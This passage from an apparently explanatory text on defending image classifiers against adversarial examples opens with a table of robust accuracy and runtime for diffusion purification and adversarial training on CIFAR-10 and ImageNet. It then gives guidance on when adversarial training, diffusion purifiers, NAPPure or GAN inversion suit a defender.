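| Lee and Kim's purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD with EOT | 91% | 57% | 4,700 denoising steps | none |
| MeanSparse (adversarial training) | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, AutoAttack | 78% | 60% | one classifier pass | none |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, PGD with EOT | 71% | 42% | 6,200 denoising steps | none |

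Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on an Nvidia V100, where the classifier alone took 0.055 seconds. Faster samplers can shorten DiffPure's runtime, but using fewer denoising steps lowered robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests.

A defender who can retrain the classifier and expects attacks within a known norm should start with adversarial training. It has the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and adds no time to classifying each image. If a generator can model the data well, also perturbing its latent code during training can help against unfamiliar attacks.

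A purifier makes more sense when the classifier can't be changed, for example because another company supplies it. For varied colour photographs, a diffusion model is the better choice if a delay of several seconds is acceptable. If the likely changes to the image are blur or stickers, NAPPure, which estimates the transformation along with the image, is more suitable than plain denoising.

GAN inversion remains reasonable for a fixed classifier on simple images with few classes, such as digits or aligned faces, when the likely attacks are transferred from other models and the attacker does not know about the projection. For faces, an encoder with resampled fine codes, as Serez and colleagues use, needs only one pass, so it suits systems for which a diffusion model is too slow. Inversion is also useful when the defender wants the estimated perturbation, for instance to investigate the kind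 of attack used, and does not rely on the projection to keep the label correct.
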